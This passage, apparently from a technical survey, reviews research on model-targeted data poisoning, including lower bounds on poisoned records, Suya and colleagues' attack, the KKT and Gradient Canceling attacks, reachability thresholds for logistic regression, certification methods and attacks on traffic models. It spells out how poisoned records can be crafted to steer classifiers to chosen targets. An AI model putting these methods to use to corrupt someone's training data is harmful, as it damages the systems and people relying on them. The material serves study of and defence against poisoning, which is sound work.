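| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 42.0% | 29.6% |
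| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 47.6% | 37.7% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 15 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 45 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 83 | 9.4% | 4.6% |

The percentages are poisoning ratios. As a poisoning share, the 5,458 records for MNIST 1–7 are about 30% of the whole training set, which few outsiders could supply. The 32 records for Dogfish are less than 2% by either measure.

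The stopping distance was 0.01 for Adult, 0.1 for MNIST 1–7 and 2.0 for Dogfish. A distance of 2.0 is loose, because it lets the induced model confidently misclassify a record that the target fits perfectly. The Dogfish attacks therefore appear to need somewhat fewer added records than they would under a stricter rule. The induced model still did what the attacker wanted, with an accuracy of 89.8%, close to the target's 89.3%.

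### Reading the gap

On Adult, the lower bound is 86–89% of the number of records the attack used, so Suya and colleagues describe the attack as close to optimal on that data set. The bound is only about half the number used on Dogfish, and from half to about four fifths on MNIST 1–7. On these two data sets, either the attack uses more records than it needs or the bound is too low.

Suya and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They plotted the bound given by each intermediate model, which peaked in the middle of the attack and then fell. Running the attack for longer wouldn't raise the bound, so they suspect that it is already near the true minimum. But they only tried models that the attack passed through, and another model might give a much higher bound, so the peak is weak evidence for either explanation. They also computed bounds for the models induced by the KKT attack and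 found similar gaps.

Each bound in the table applies to the induced model, not the original target. The attack only gets near the target, so it would be unfair to compare the number of records it adds with the minimum needed to reach the target exactly. Suya and colleagues ran the algorithm again with the induced model as the new target, and reported the highest bound from that run.

They had a more direct option, a corollary to Theorem 2 that covers every model within $\epsilon$ of the target. It assumes that if one model is within $\epsilon$ of another, the second is within $k\epsilon$ of the first, which is true of the hinge loss for a suitable $k$. The bound becomes

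$$T\;\ge\;\frac{L(\theta^*)-L(\theta)-N\lambda R_{\max}-Nk\epsilon}{D(\theta,\theta^*)+\lambda R_{\max}+k\epsilon}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is an upper limit on $R$. The allowances in the numerator are large. For a support vector machine the simplest choice of $R_{\max}$ is $1/\lambda$, which subtracts a full unit of loss for every clean record. On MNIST 1–7 that is 13,007, while the total clean loss of the 10%-error target was only 4,941. The numerator is negative whatever the rival, so the bound is useless. Suya and colleagues point out that a more careful comparison of the penalties would tighten it.

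The table has no bounds for logistic regression because the denominator requires the largest loss gap over all permitted records, and the search for that gap may find only a local maximum. Underestimating the gap would make the denominator too small and the computed lower bound too high, while overestimating it would give a weaker but still valid bound.

More importantly, each lower bound applies to only one target model, and an attacker may be able to reach the same goal with another model that takes fewer added records. Many models have an error rate of 10%, for example, and some take far fewer records than others. The better-chosen target described earlier took only 2,432 records, well under the bound of 3,850 in the table. (The earlier comparison gives 5,810 records for the original target, where the main experiment has 5,458.) On Adult, using the high-loss targets described earlier,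 Suya and colleagues needed between 1,179 and 1,268 records to bring a support vector machine's accuracy on each of three subgroups down to 0%. All of these counts are below the smallest Adult bound in the table.

A defender therefore can't treat 3,850 as the number of bad records that MNIST 1–7 can tolerate. Finding that number would require the minimum over every model the attacker would accept, which nobody has computed. Ma, Zhu and Hsu gave an earlier lower bound, but it applies only when the victim trains with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record.

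### Comparison with other attacks

Suya and colleagues compared the two model-targeted methods by running their own attack first, then giving the KKT attack the same target and the same number of records. They also compared the two at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of that number. The figures below are the induced models' accuracy at the full number, measured on the subgroup for Adult. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker.

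| Data and goal | Victim's model | Records added | KKT attack | Suya and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, second subgroup | Support vector machine | 2,097 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult, second subgroup | Logistic regression | 1,630 | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | Support vector machine | 5,458 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | Logistic regression | 2,113 | 96.4% | 90.4% |
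| Dogfish, 30% error | Support vector machine | 169 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | Logistic regression | 181 | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The KKT attack mostly fails on logistic regression. On Dogfish, it left the model slightly more accurate than the clean one, which scored 98.5%. It fails because the attacker has to find the whole poisoned set in one attempt, and that search is far from convex with the logistic loss. Suya and colleagues' attack also faces a non-convex search, but only for one record at a time, and the next record can make up for a mediocre one.

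For support vector machines, the two attacks did about equally well at raising overall error, though the KKT attack did better for the 15% error target on MNIST 1–7, lowering accuracy to 82.7% compared with 85.9% for the new attack. For the 10% error target on MNIST, both attacks produced the same accuracy, but the KKT attack did not reliably approach the target's parameters. A model can match the target's overall error without being close to the target. Confining errors to one subgroup takes more precision. In the first Adult subgroup, the new attack's final distance from the target was less than 2% of the KKT attack's.

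The KKT attack was also erratic. Accuracy in that subgroup fell to 1.1% with 80% of the records but was 15.4% with all of them. Suya and colleagues think this happens because the attack is designed to reproduce the target exactly, which no set of so few records can do. An attacker who could try several sizes and keep the best would do better than the results in the table.

When given a good target, the new model-targeted attack also beat methods that pursue a goal directly. On MNIST 1–7, the strongest of these was the min-max attack, which adds records that the current model fits worst. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, the min-max attack reduced a support vector machine's accuracy to 97.0%, while the model-targeted attack reduced it to 96.2%. At 30%, the accuracies were 92.9% and 84.3%. The advantage was large only at ratios that a real attacker would probably not manage.

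Copying members of the chosen Adult subgroup and reversing their labels also worked fairly well. With as many records as the improved attack needed to reach 0% accuracy, this method left support vector machines with accuracies of 31.4%, 2.8% and 15.5% on the three subgroups. An optimiser has little room to do better on Adult because 53 of the dataset's 57 features can only be 0 or 1.

Suya and colleagues also tried to make a small neural network, which the theorems don't cover, read 1s as 7s. Even at the same poisoning ratio, the effect of reversing labels varied widely with the network's random starting weights and the way training divided the data into batches. After they removed both sources of variation, their own algorithm lowered accuracy on the 1s by less than 2%, even with about half as many poisoned records as clean ones. They had to modify the attack to make it work. For such a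 network, there may be no single number of added records needed to produce a chosen model.

### Why Dogfish is cheap and MNIST 1–7 is not

Dogfish's smaller size explains only part of the difference in counts. For roughly 10% error, MNIST 1–7 also took about 24 times as many poisoned records per clean record as Dogfish did.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for the cause in the data. They ran four leading attacks, including the two above, on several data sets at a poisoning ratio of 3%. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one data set, but the damage varied enormously between data sets, which suggested that the data mattered more than the choice of attack.

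They proposed three measurements, all based on the scores that the clean model gives to records. The separation is the gap between the average scores of the two classes. The spread is the standard deviation of scores within a class. The permitted range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted record can have. Their results for support vector machines include these:

| Data set | Error before poisoning | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
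|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

When the classes are far apart relative to their spread, few records lie near the boundary, so moving it slightly causes few errors. A wide permitted range lets the attacker place a mislabelled record very far on the wrong side, where its loss is large and it strongly affects the model. The error rate before poisoning is a poor guide to how much poisoning will raise it. Removing the emails nearest the boundary from the Enron data cut the initial error to 0.2%, but poisoning then raised it by 33.1 percentage points.

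Dogfish and MNIST 1–7 have similarly well separated classes, but the range of permitted values is about 4 times the separation for MNIST 1–7 and about 20 times for Dogfish. In MNIST 1–7, each pixel must stay between 0 and 1. In Dogfish, each of the 2,048 features may take any value between the lowest and highest found in the data, and an attacker can push all of them to whichever extreme helps, a combination that no real photograph would produce.

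An experiment on MNIST 1–7 supports this explanation. Suya, Zhang and colleagues left the clean images unchanged but let poisoned images have pixel values up to a maximum $c$. Values above 1 don't correspond to real images, so the test is hypothetical, but it changes only the permitted range.

| Maximum pixel value | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|
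| 1 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 0.02 |

With a maximum of 5, MNIST 1–7 has the same ratio as Dogfish, and poisoning does almost the same damage to both. The single-number example showed the same effect for a mean. Filters that discard outlying records have the opposite effect. On Dogfish, a pair of filters raised the ratio from 0.05 to 0.12 and roughly halved the increase in error.

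The theory behind these measurements is incomplete. For data with one feature, where each class follows a bell curve of the same width, Suya, Zhang and colleagues worked out the most damaging attack exactly, under the simplifying assumption that the model's weight is either 1 or $-1$. The attacker puts every poisoned record at one end or the other of the permitted range, with the wrong label. For general data they proved only an upper bound:

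$$\text{error after poisoning}\;\le\;\text{clean model's average loss}\;+\;\epsilon\times\text{largest loss on a permitted record}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoning ratio, and the permitted range limits the last term. The reasoning is similar to that of Theorem 2. The clean model is always a candidate, so the induced model's total loss on the mixture can't exceed the clean model's.

The bound is loose. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, an improved version of it allows an error of up to about 20% on MNIST 1–7 and 35% on Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. No attack so far has done much damage on MNIST 1–7, but nobody has proved that a better one would fail. Better attacks probably exist, because an optimal attack never gets weaker with a larger budget, and some of the current ones did less damage on the Enron data as they added more records.

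In the Dogfish experiments, the attackers could see the test images, and with so few images and so many features, the attacks exploited quirks of those particular images. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, the model's error was 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images. A ratio of 0.1%, or about two records, raised the test error to 9.5%, while the training error stayed below 1%. Suya, Zhang and colleagues therefore used both sets of images to estimate the damage in their main results. The earlier finding that 32 records cause 10% error is also based on test images, and if the attackers used the same images to choose that target, the error on new photographs would be lower.

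Having many features may help an attacker even without extreme values. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) studies linear and logistic regression when the victim limits each record's influence, for instance by clipping large gradients. Its main theorem assumes that the clean features are distributed evenly in all directions. Roughly, an attacker can then reach any target model once the poisoning ratio exceeds 13 divided by the square root of the number of features. For a million features, that is 1.3%. For linear regression, the attacker can draw features from the same distribution as the clean ones and label them with the target model's own predictions, so the features alone wouldn't reveal which records are poisoned. The theorem's constants are too large to yield a useful figure for Dogfish, but Dogfish fits the trend that more features make the attack easier.

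The number of records needed to attack a subgroup also depends on the subgroup. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that subgroups differ little in how hard they are to attack when the clean model is inaccurate overall, but differ a lot when the data is well separated. The results on Adult are consistent with this, since the clean support vector machine is only 78.5% accurate there and the three subgroups took similar numbers of records.

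The minimum is harder to find for other kinds of tampering. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only change labels and wants to alter the prediction for one test record. They prove that computing a data set's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so they compute lower and upper bounds instead. For attackers who add records to produce a target model, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) derives a threshold that can be computed without any training.

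## Which models are out of reach at a given share of poisoned data?

An attacker who can supply only a few percent of the records needs a way to rule out target models that are out of reach. Theorem 2 can do this, but for logistic regression its bound depends on a search that may stop at a local maximum instead of the global one. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu avoid both the search and any training by comparing the gradient of the clean loss at the target with the largest gradient that poisoned records could offset.

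### Cancelling the clean gradient

Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the loss over the clean records, calculated at the target model $\theta^*$, and let $g_p$ be the same average over the poisoned records. Lu and colleagues call the target reachable at a poisoning share $p$ if the attacker can find permitted records for which

$$(1-p)\,g_c+p\,g_p=0$$

The KKT attack relies on the same condition, written with sums and a penalty term. Lu and colleagues measure budgets by the poisoning ratio $\epsilon$, which corresponds to a share of $p=\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. A 3% ratio is a 2.9% share, and a 100% ratio is a 50% share. In terms of the ratio, the condition becomes $g_c+\epsilon\,g_p=0$.

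In the single-number example, this gives a minimum ratio of 100%, matching the hundred 1s that the attack added to a hundred clean records.

If an attacker can reach a target model with a given share of poisoned data, they can also reach it with any larger share, provided they may submit copies of clean records. Those copies can fill the extra places without changing the overall mix of data. Some targets are out of reach at every share, such as a mean of 1.5 when no number can be larger than 1.

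### Least squares has no threshold

Least-squares regression predicts a number $y$ and uses the loss $\frac12(y-\theta^\top x)^2$, so the gradient for a record is $(\theta^\top x-y)\,x$. If features and labels are unbounded, the gradient can be any vector, and any positive share of poisoned data is enough to reach any target.

An attacker can give every poisoned record the features $x=g_c$ and the label $y=\theta^{*\top}g_c+1/\epsilon$. Each record then has the gradient $-g_c/\epsilon$, so at a ratio of $\epsilon$ the poisoned records exactly cancel the clean gradient. The label is 10 units above the target's own prediction at a ratio of 10%, and 1,000 units above at 0.1%, so a smaller ratio requires more extreme records. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern on synthetic data. Their attack produced the target at every ratio they tried, but it placed the poisoned points farther from the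 clean ones as the ratio fell.

Statisticians have long known that one bad record can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. The reachability result shows that an attacker can also choose where the fit ends up.

### Logistic regression has one

For logistic regression, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y\,\theta^\top x$ is the margin, and the gradient is $-y\,x/(1+e^m)$. Taking the inner product of this gradient with the target's own weights gives

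$$\theta^{*\top}g(x,y)=-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

A negative value means that training on the record would lengthen the target's weight vector, and a positive value means that it would shorten it. A record can shorten the weights without limit, because the target may misclassify it by any margin. Its power to lengthen them is limited:

| Margin under the target | Push towards longer weights |
|---|---|
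| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.01 |

Moving a record farther from the decision boundary gives it more leverage, but the target model also fits it better, which shrinks its gradient. Beyond a margin of 1.28, the gradient shrinks faster than the leverage grows.

At a harmful target, the clean data usually push towards shorter weights, because the target confidently misclassifies many clean records. The inner product $\theta^{*\top}g_c$ is then positive, and the poisoned records have to supply an equal push in the other direction. Each can supply at most 0.28, so the poisoning ratio must satisfy

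$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\theta^{*\top}g_c}{0.28}$$

An inner product of 0.028 requires poisoned data equal to 10% of the clean data, or about 9% of the combined data. An inner product of 0.28 requires as many poisoned records as clean ones. With less poisoned data than required, no set of poisoned records produces the target model, however extreme their features.

If feature values are unbounded, meeting the threshold is also enough. The attacker places every poisoned record at $x=\alpha\,g_c$ with the label $+1$. Their gradients then all point along $g_c$, so the attacker only has to find the right $\alpha$. If $m$ is the margin of these records, the condition reduces to $\epsilon\,m/(1+e^m)=\theta^{*\top}g_c$, which has a solution whenever the ratio $\epsilon$ is at or above the threshold. When the inner product is zero or negative, the threshold is zero, and any positive share is enough.

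The formula is also the special case of Theorem 2 in which the rival is a copy of the target with very slightly smaller weights. The rival's lead on the clean data is then proportional to $\theta^{*\top}g_c$, and the most that one record can take off that lead is proportional to 0.28. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the threshold. With unlimited features, every rival that isn't a scaled-down copy of the target gives a bound of zero, because a record can favour the target over it by an unlimited amount.

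Lu and colleagues work through an example with three clean records. Their feature values are 1, $-1$ and 0, and their labels are $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$. Logistic regression trained on these records gives the feature zero weight and every record a two-thirds probability of being positive. The target model has parameters twice as large, which raises the probability to 80%. The inner product at this target is 0.185, so the threshold ratio is about 66%, or 1.99 poisoned records for three clean ones. Adding two positive records with feature value 0 produces the target exactly, because four of the five records are then positive.

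The threshold omits the penalty on large weights, which also pushes towards shorter ones. Including the squared penalty in the same calculation gives

$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\theta^{*\top}g_c+\lambda\|\theta^*\|_2^2}{0.28-\lambda\|\theta^*\|_2^2}$$

If $\lambda\|\theta^*\|_2^2$ exceeds 0.28, regularisation puts the target out of reach however much poisoned data the attacker supplies.

### Out of reach doesn't mean out of harm's way

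In the three-record example, the target labels every record just as the clean model does, so the attacker's two records only increase the model's confidence. An attacker who wants particular wrong answers can halve all the target's weights, which lowers the threshold without changing any answer. As the weights shrink towards zero, so does the threshold.

Limits on feature values keep an attacker from exploiting this indefinitely. If a model's weights are tiny, a record needs huge feature values to have a margin of 1.28, which may be impossible for a real image or email. With such limits, an attacker must still meet the threshold, but meeting it may no longer be enough.

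*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) studies the bounded case without a target model. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, half the poisoned records carry each label, and the attacker chooses features that raise the loss on the clean training data. On Spambase, a standard collection of emails, adding about 69 poisoned records to about 1,380 clean ones (a ratio of 5%) lowered test accuracy by 26 percentage points. On breast cancer data, the same ratio lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and a ratio of 20% lowered it by 9.9 points.

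A local search found these attacks, so stronger ones may exist. Costa and colleagues also reformulated the problem so that a solver could bound the strongest possible attack. Their bounds were much tighter than those from the usual formulation, but it was still hard to prove that an attack was the best possible, even with an hour of computing per case.

### Zero gradient instead of best model

Lu and colleagues define reachability by a zero gradient so that the definition also covers neural networks. With a convex loss, the gradient is zero exactly where the loss is lowest. With a network, it is usually impossible to tell whether a set of parameters has the lowest possible loss, but the gradient can be calculated from the data. Training also lowers the loss in steps and settles where the gradient is close to zero.

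A zero slope at the target doesn't ensure that training will end there. The slope is also zero at the top of a hill and at a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and training rarely settles at either. Even a target at the bottom of a valley is only one of many such points, and the victim's starting weights and the order of the records help determine which valley training enters. Above the threshold, the definition guarantees at most that training would stay at the target if it began there. Lu and colleagues mention that one could add requirements on curvature or stability, but they don't pursue this.

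Their condition for networks is also necessary but not sufficient. A network converts its input into learned features, and its last layer is a linear model of those features. The poisoned records must cancel the clean gradient in the last layer, so the same kind of threshold applies there, but they must also cancel it in every earlier layer.

With more than two classes, a single record can have more influence. The limit rises from 0.28 to about 1.1 for ten classes and 3.1 for 200, which lowers the proven threshold by factors of about 4 and 11, respectively.

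### The Gradient Canceling attack

In their attack, Gradient Canceling, Lu and colleagues search directly for records that satisfy the reachability condition. The attacker calculates the clean gradient at the target once, takes a random sample of clean records as the first version of the poisoned set, and then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the average gradient of the poisoned records at the target.
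2. Adjust the records' features slightly, in the direction that shortens the vector $g_c+\epsilon\,g_p$.
3. Move any record that breaks the rules back to the nearest permitted one.

The labels stay unchanged in the experiments. Unlike Suya and colleagues' algorithm, the attack never retrains the model, and it extends the KKT attack to losses of any form. But like the KKT attack, it needs the number of poisoned records in advance, and the search over their features isn't convex.

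The targets came from parameter corruption, in which someone with access to a stored model overwrites its weights directly. This gives a benchmark for how much damage a change of a given size can do, though it isn't poisoning. On MNIST with all ten handwritten digits, an earlier poisoning attack by Lu, Kamath and Yu lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.79 percentage points at a poisoning ratio of 3%. Overwriting the weights lowered it by 22.55 points when the change was half the size of the original weights, and by 70.87 points when it was equally large.

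The poisoning attack had moved the weights farther than either, by 2.45 times their original size. Even random changes as large as the original weights caused a 67.69-point drop, so distance from the clean model is evidently a poor measure of damage. A poisoned model still has to fit the clean data in its training set, whereas an overwritten one doesn't.

Lu and colleagues used overwritten models as targets and retrained each victim model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs and TinyImageNet has 200. The ResNets are deep networks with 18 and 34 layers.

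| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Lost by overwriting | Ratio 3% | Ratio 10% | Ratio 100% | Ratio at the two-class threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 (ratio 115%) |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0% | 20.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 (ratio 248%) |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.1% | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 (ratio 98%) |
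| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 (ratio 129%) |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 (ratio 108%) |

At a ratio of 3%, the earlier attack had reduced the two ResNets' performance by 5.5 and 4.4 points, so much of the original gap came from weak attacks rather than an inherent limit. At the threshold, poisoning did nearly as much damage as overwriting. But the thresholds are around 100% or more, so an attacker would have to supply at least about half of the training set.

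Those thresholds are not proven minimums. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the two-class limit of 0.28 because it predicted their results better than the limits for 10 and 200 classes. But one of their tests suggests that this limit overstates how much poisoned data is needed. The target was a logistic regression model that their earlier attack had produced at a ratio of 100%, yet the two-class formula gave it a threshold of 233%. A ratio of 100% was enough to produce that model, unless its training had stopped well short of a zero gradient.

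For logistic regression on MNIST, the proven threshold is a poisoning ratio of about 29%, so the target is out of reach at 10%. The attack at 10% still did 90% of the damage that the target would have done. Halving the target's weights raised the loss of accuracy at a ratio of 3% from 23.0 to 44.1 points. At 100%, the loss reached 79.6 points, more than the target's own 70.9. The attack had clearly not produced its target, but a larger loss of accuracy suits an indiscriminate attacker just as well.

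The table also overstates the attack's strength, because its poisoned images could contain pixel values outside the range found in real ones. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the loss for logistic regression at a ratio of 10% fell from 63.8 to 26.8 points, and the loss for the convolutional network fell from 20.1 to 12.5.

The predicted threshold matched the attack's results most closely on simple problems. In one test with two features and 200 records, every target model misclassified every record, and Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy from 100% to zero only when the poisoning ratio reached the predicted value. The match was weaker with more features, which Lu and colleagues think is because poisoned records become harder to find.

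### Adding records one at a time to a network

Suya and colleagues tried their own algorithm on a small network, in the experiment where accuracy on handwritten 1s barely changed. The loss-based distance to the target fell sharply within the first few steps, so the attack seemed to be working by the algorithm's own measure. They don't know why this drop had so little effect on accuracy, but suspect a mismatch between the loss and the attacker's goal. Perhaps the network learned to fit the strange records that the search found without changing its answers on real digits.

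Their remedy was to have the algorithm choose from a pool of real images instead of searching over all possible ones. They made the pool by setting aside half of the data and giving those images wrong labels. When the attacker knew the victim's starting weights, the attack brought the network steadily to the target and clearly beat random label reversal. Knowing the starting weights is unrealistic, however. With ten different sets of unknown weights, the attack was weaker and its results varied widely, though it still beat random label reversal. On convolutional networks, accuracy jumped erratically even while the loss converged smoothly.

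### Distance as a predictor for single images

Another use of parameter distance is to predict, without running any attack, which test images are hard to attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this for an attacker who imperceptibly changes 1% of the training images, keeps the correct labels, and wants the model to give one particular test image a chosen wrong label.

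Success rates vary widely around the average. Across 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, each with nine possible wrong labels, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in all eight trials in 59% of these cases, but less than 40% of the time in 17% of them.

The first predictor is how consistently a model classifies the image correctly during ordinary training. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models for 40 passes through the data and recorded how often each test image received the right label. They then attacked the 50 most and 50 least consistent images in each class, using every wrong label and eight starting points, for a total of 72,000 attacks. For aeroplanes, success fell from 93.83% on the least consistent images to 47.28% on the most consistent. Part of that gap may be trivial, since the clean model already gave the chosen wrong label in 1,135 of the 9,000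 combinations of image and label. Xu and colleagues excluded these when they compared wrong labels, but don't mention excluding them from the comparison between the least and most consistent images.

Consistency can't indicate which wrong label is easiest to produce, so they also defined a poisoning distance. Starting from the clean parameters $\theta_c$, they calculate the gradient $g$ of the loss on the test image with the wrong label attached. The poisoning distance is the smallest single step that changes the model's answer to that label:

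$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ \text{the model } \theta_c-\eta\,g \text{ gives the wrong label}\}$$

The resulting model resembles a target model, but Xu and colleagues never try to produce it by poisoning. They use it only to measure how difficult an attack is, including by putting it into Lu, Kamath and Yu's formula to calculate the minimum amount of poisoned data needed.

One experiment compared, for each true class, the wrong label that was hardest to produce with the one that was easiest. For ships, success rose from 67% for the hardest label to 93% for the easiest, and the average distance fell from 0.119 to 0.085, as predicted. The easier label had the smaller distance in eight of the ten classes. The exceptions were horses, where the easier label had the larger distance (0.137 against 0.106), and cats, where the two distances were almost equal. The differences were mostly no larger than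 the variation between images, so the distance is more useful for ranking many cases than for judging one.

The minimum budgets are less informative as absolute numbers. Their averages for these groups of attacks ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, below the attacker's 1%, so on average the formula ruled out none of the groups, even though many of the attacks failed. A shortage of poisoned records doesn't seem to explain those failures, because raising the budget from 1% to 5% on ten of the most consistently classified images increased success only from 64% to 73%.

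On TinyImageNet, consistency no longer predicted whether the attack would succeed. For one wrong label, the attack succeeded in 66% of trials with the most consistent images and 25% with the least consistent, the opposite of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models not having learned the 200 classes well from only 500 training images per class.

### No convergence proof for networks

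As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof that adding records makes the training of a non-convex model converge to a chosen target. The nearest results solve different problems. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) proves convergence for an algorithm that solves general problems in which one optimisation contains another, non-convex one. Second-order stationarity requires a zero gradient and also excludes points where the loss curves downwards in any direction, which addresses one weakness of the zero-gradient definition. But a victim's ordinary training run need not end at the solution this algorithm finds.

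Another approach follows the training run itself. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates, for each parameter, an interval containing every value that training could reach under a given kind of poisoning. Any target outside these intervals is out of reach, whether or not the loss is convex, but a target inside them may also be unreachable because the intervals are wider than they need to be. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a broader framework that also covers differential privacy and the removal of records from trained models.

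Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, eliminate the excess width by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the exact worst-case attack for fixed starting weights and a fixed order of records. The attacker's goal can be any of several functions of the final model, so the method could in principle find how close an attack can bring the model to a target.

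The method can represent neural networks, but the experiments used only linear models with at most 320 training records. On a set of 100 records, Sosnin and colleagues could prove within an hour that they had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed at most five labels. In all of the experiments, the older interval methods guaranteed only that accuracy would be at least 0%, which is true of any model.

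## Does convergence hold when records are altered and the model is constrained?

In traffic management, an attacker may find it easier to alter records than to add them. Phones and vehicles report their movements to a central server, and someone who compromises a device or a communication channel can change what it sends. Traffic models often have to obey physical limits too, such as a plausible range for how fast a queue of cars clears a junction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, study an attacker who slightly alters existing records to steer such a model to a chosen target. (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems.)

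Like Mei and Zhu, they nest the victim's training inside the attacker's search. The attacker chooses the data $D$ to minimise the squared distance between the induced model and the target:

$$G(D)=\|\hat\theta(D)-\theta^*\|_2^2$$

A hard limit on the total change to the data replaces Mei and Zhu's effort term. The attacker knows all the training data and the training method, and a target counts as attainable only if training on some data set within the limit produces it.

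### Why gradients fail at a constraint

In the single-number example, training returns the mean of 100 records. Suppose a physical limit now caps the model at 0.3, so that training returns either the mean or 0.3, whichever is smaller. The effect of changing one record by 0.1 then depends on where the mean is:

| Mean of the records | Model's change if one record rises by 0.1 | Model's change if one record falls by 0.1 |
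|---|---|---|
| Well below 0.3 | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| Exactly 0.3 | 0 | −0.001 |
| Well above 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model changes continuously as the records are altered, but there is a kink where the cap starts to bind, and no single gradient describes the model's response in both directions there. Mei and Zhu's formula for that response assumes that the training loss has zero slope at the best model. At a binding cap the slope is usually not zero, because the loss would keep falling if the model could move past the cap.

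Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an inner problem that finds the smallest $y$ satisfying $y\ge x$ and $y\ge -x$, which is $|x|$. Their attacker starts at $x=0$ and wants to maximise $x+2y$, which equals $x+2|x|$. Moving right raises this at a rate of 3, and moving left raises it at a rate of 1. The attacker should therefore move right, but the objective has no gradient at zero for the attacker to follow.

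### The semi-derivative method

The semi-derivative is the rate of change in one chosen direction. For a change $\Delta$ to the data, it is

$$G'(D;\Delta)=\lim_{t\to 0^+}\frac{G(D+t\Delta)-G(D)}{t}$$

Only positive values of $t$ count, so the rates for $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ can differ in size.

To calculate it, the attacker needs to know how the trained model responds to $\Delta$. The response $d$ is the solution of a small auxiliary problem:

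$$\min_d\;\tfrac12\,d^\top H d+(C\Delta)^\top d$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of the Lagrangian, which is the training loss plus each constraint weighted by how hard training pushes against it. $C\Delta$ is the change in the Lagrangian's gradient caused by the data change. The auxiliary problem also includes a linear approximation of every constraint that the current model touches. If training pushes against a constraint, the model has to stay on it. If the model only touches a constraint, it may move away from it but not cross it. These rules reproduce the table for the capped example.

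The attack repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on the current data and note which constraints bind.
2. For each record, take a random direction of change and use the auxiliary problem to calculate its effect on $G$.
3. Choose the record with the largest effect, find the direction that lowers $G$ fastest, and alter the record slightly in that direction.
4. Retrain, and stop when progress is negligible or the changes reach their limit.

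The formula for the response requires that the binding constraints restrict the model in independent ways, and that the Lagrangian curve upwards in every direction that keeps the model on the constraints it pushes against. Wang and colleagues' $|x|$ example fails the first condition at zero because both constraints bind on a single number, but the semi-derivative still exists there.

### A geometric rate, on strong assumptions

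The convergence theorem assumes that $G$ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\sigma$ in every direction, and that its second derivative never exceeds $L$. If $D_0$ is the original data and $D_k$ is the data after $k$ steps, then

$$G(D_k)\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac{\sigma}{L}\Big)^k\,G(D_0)$$

(The printed theorem reverses the differences, which would make this a lower bound, but the proof gives the version above.) If $\sigma/L$ is 0.1, the squared distance falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

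A step whose length is the steepest downward slope divided by $L$ lowers $G$ by at least $\text{slope}^2/2L$. Strong convexity limits the remaining gap to at most $\text{slope}^2/2\sigma$, so each step removes at least a fraction $\sigma/L$ of the gap.

Wang and colleagues say that the assumption on $G$ holds when the attacker uses squared distance, but this doesn't follow. Squared distance is strongly convex in the model's parameters, but the theorem requires strong convexity in the data, which affect the distance only through retraining.

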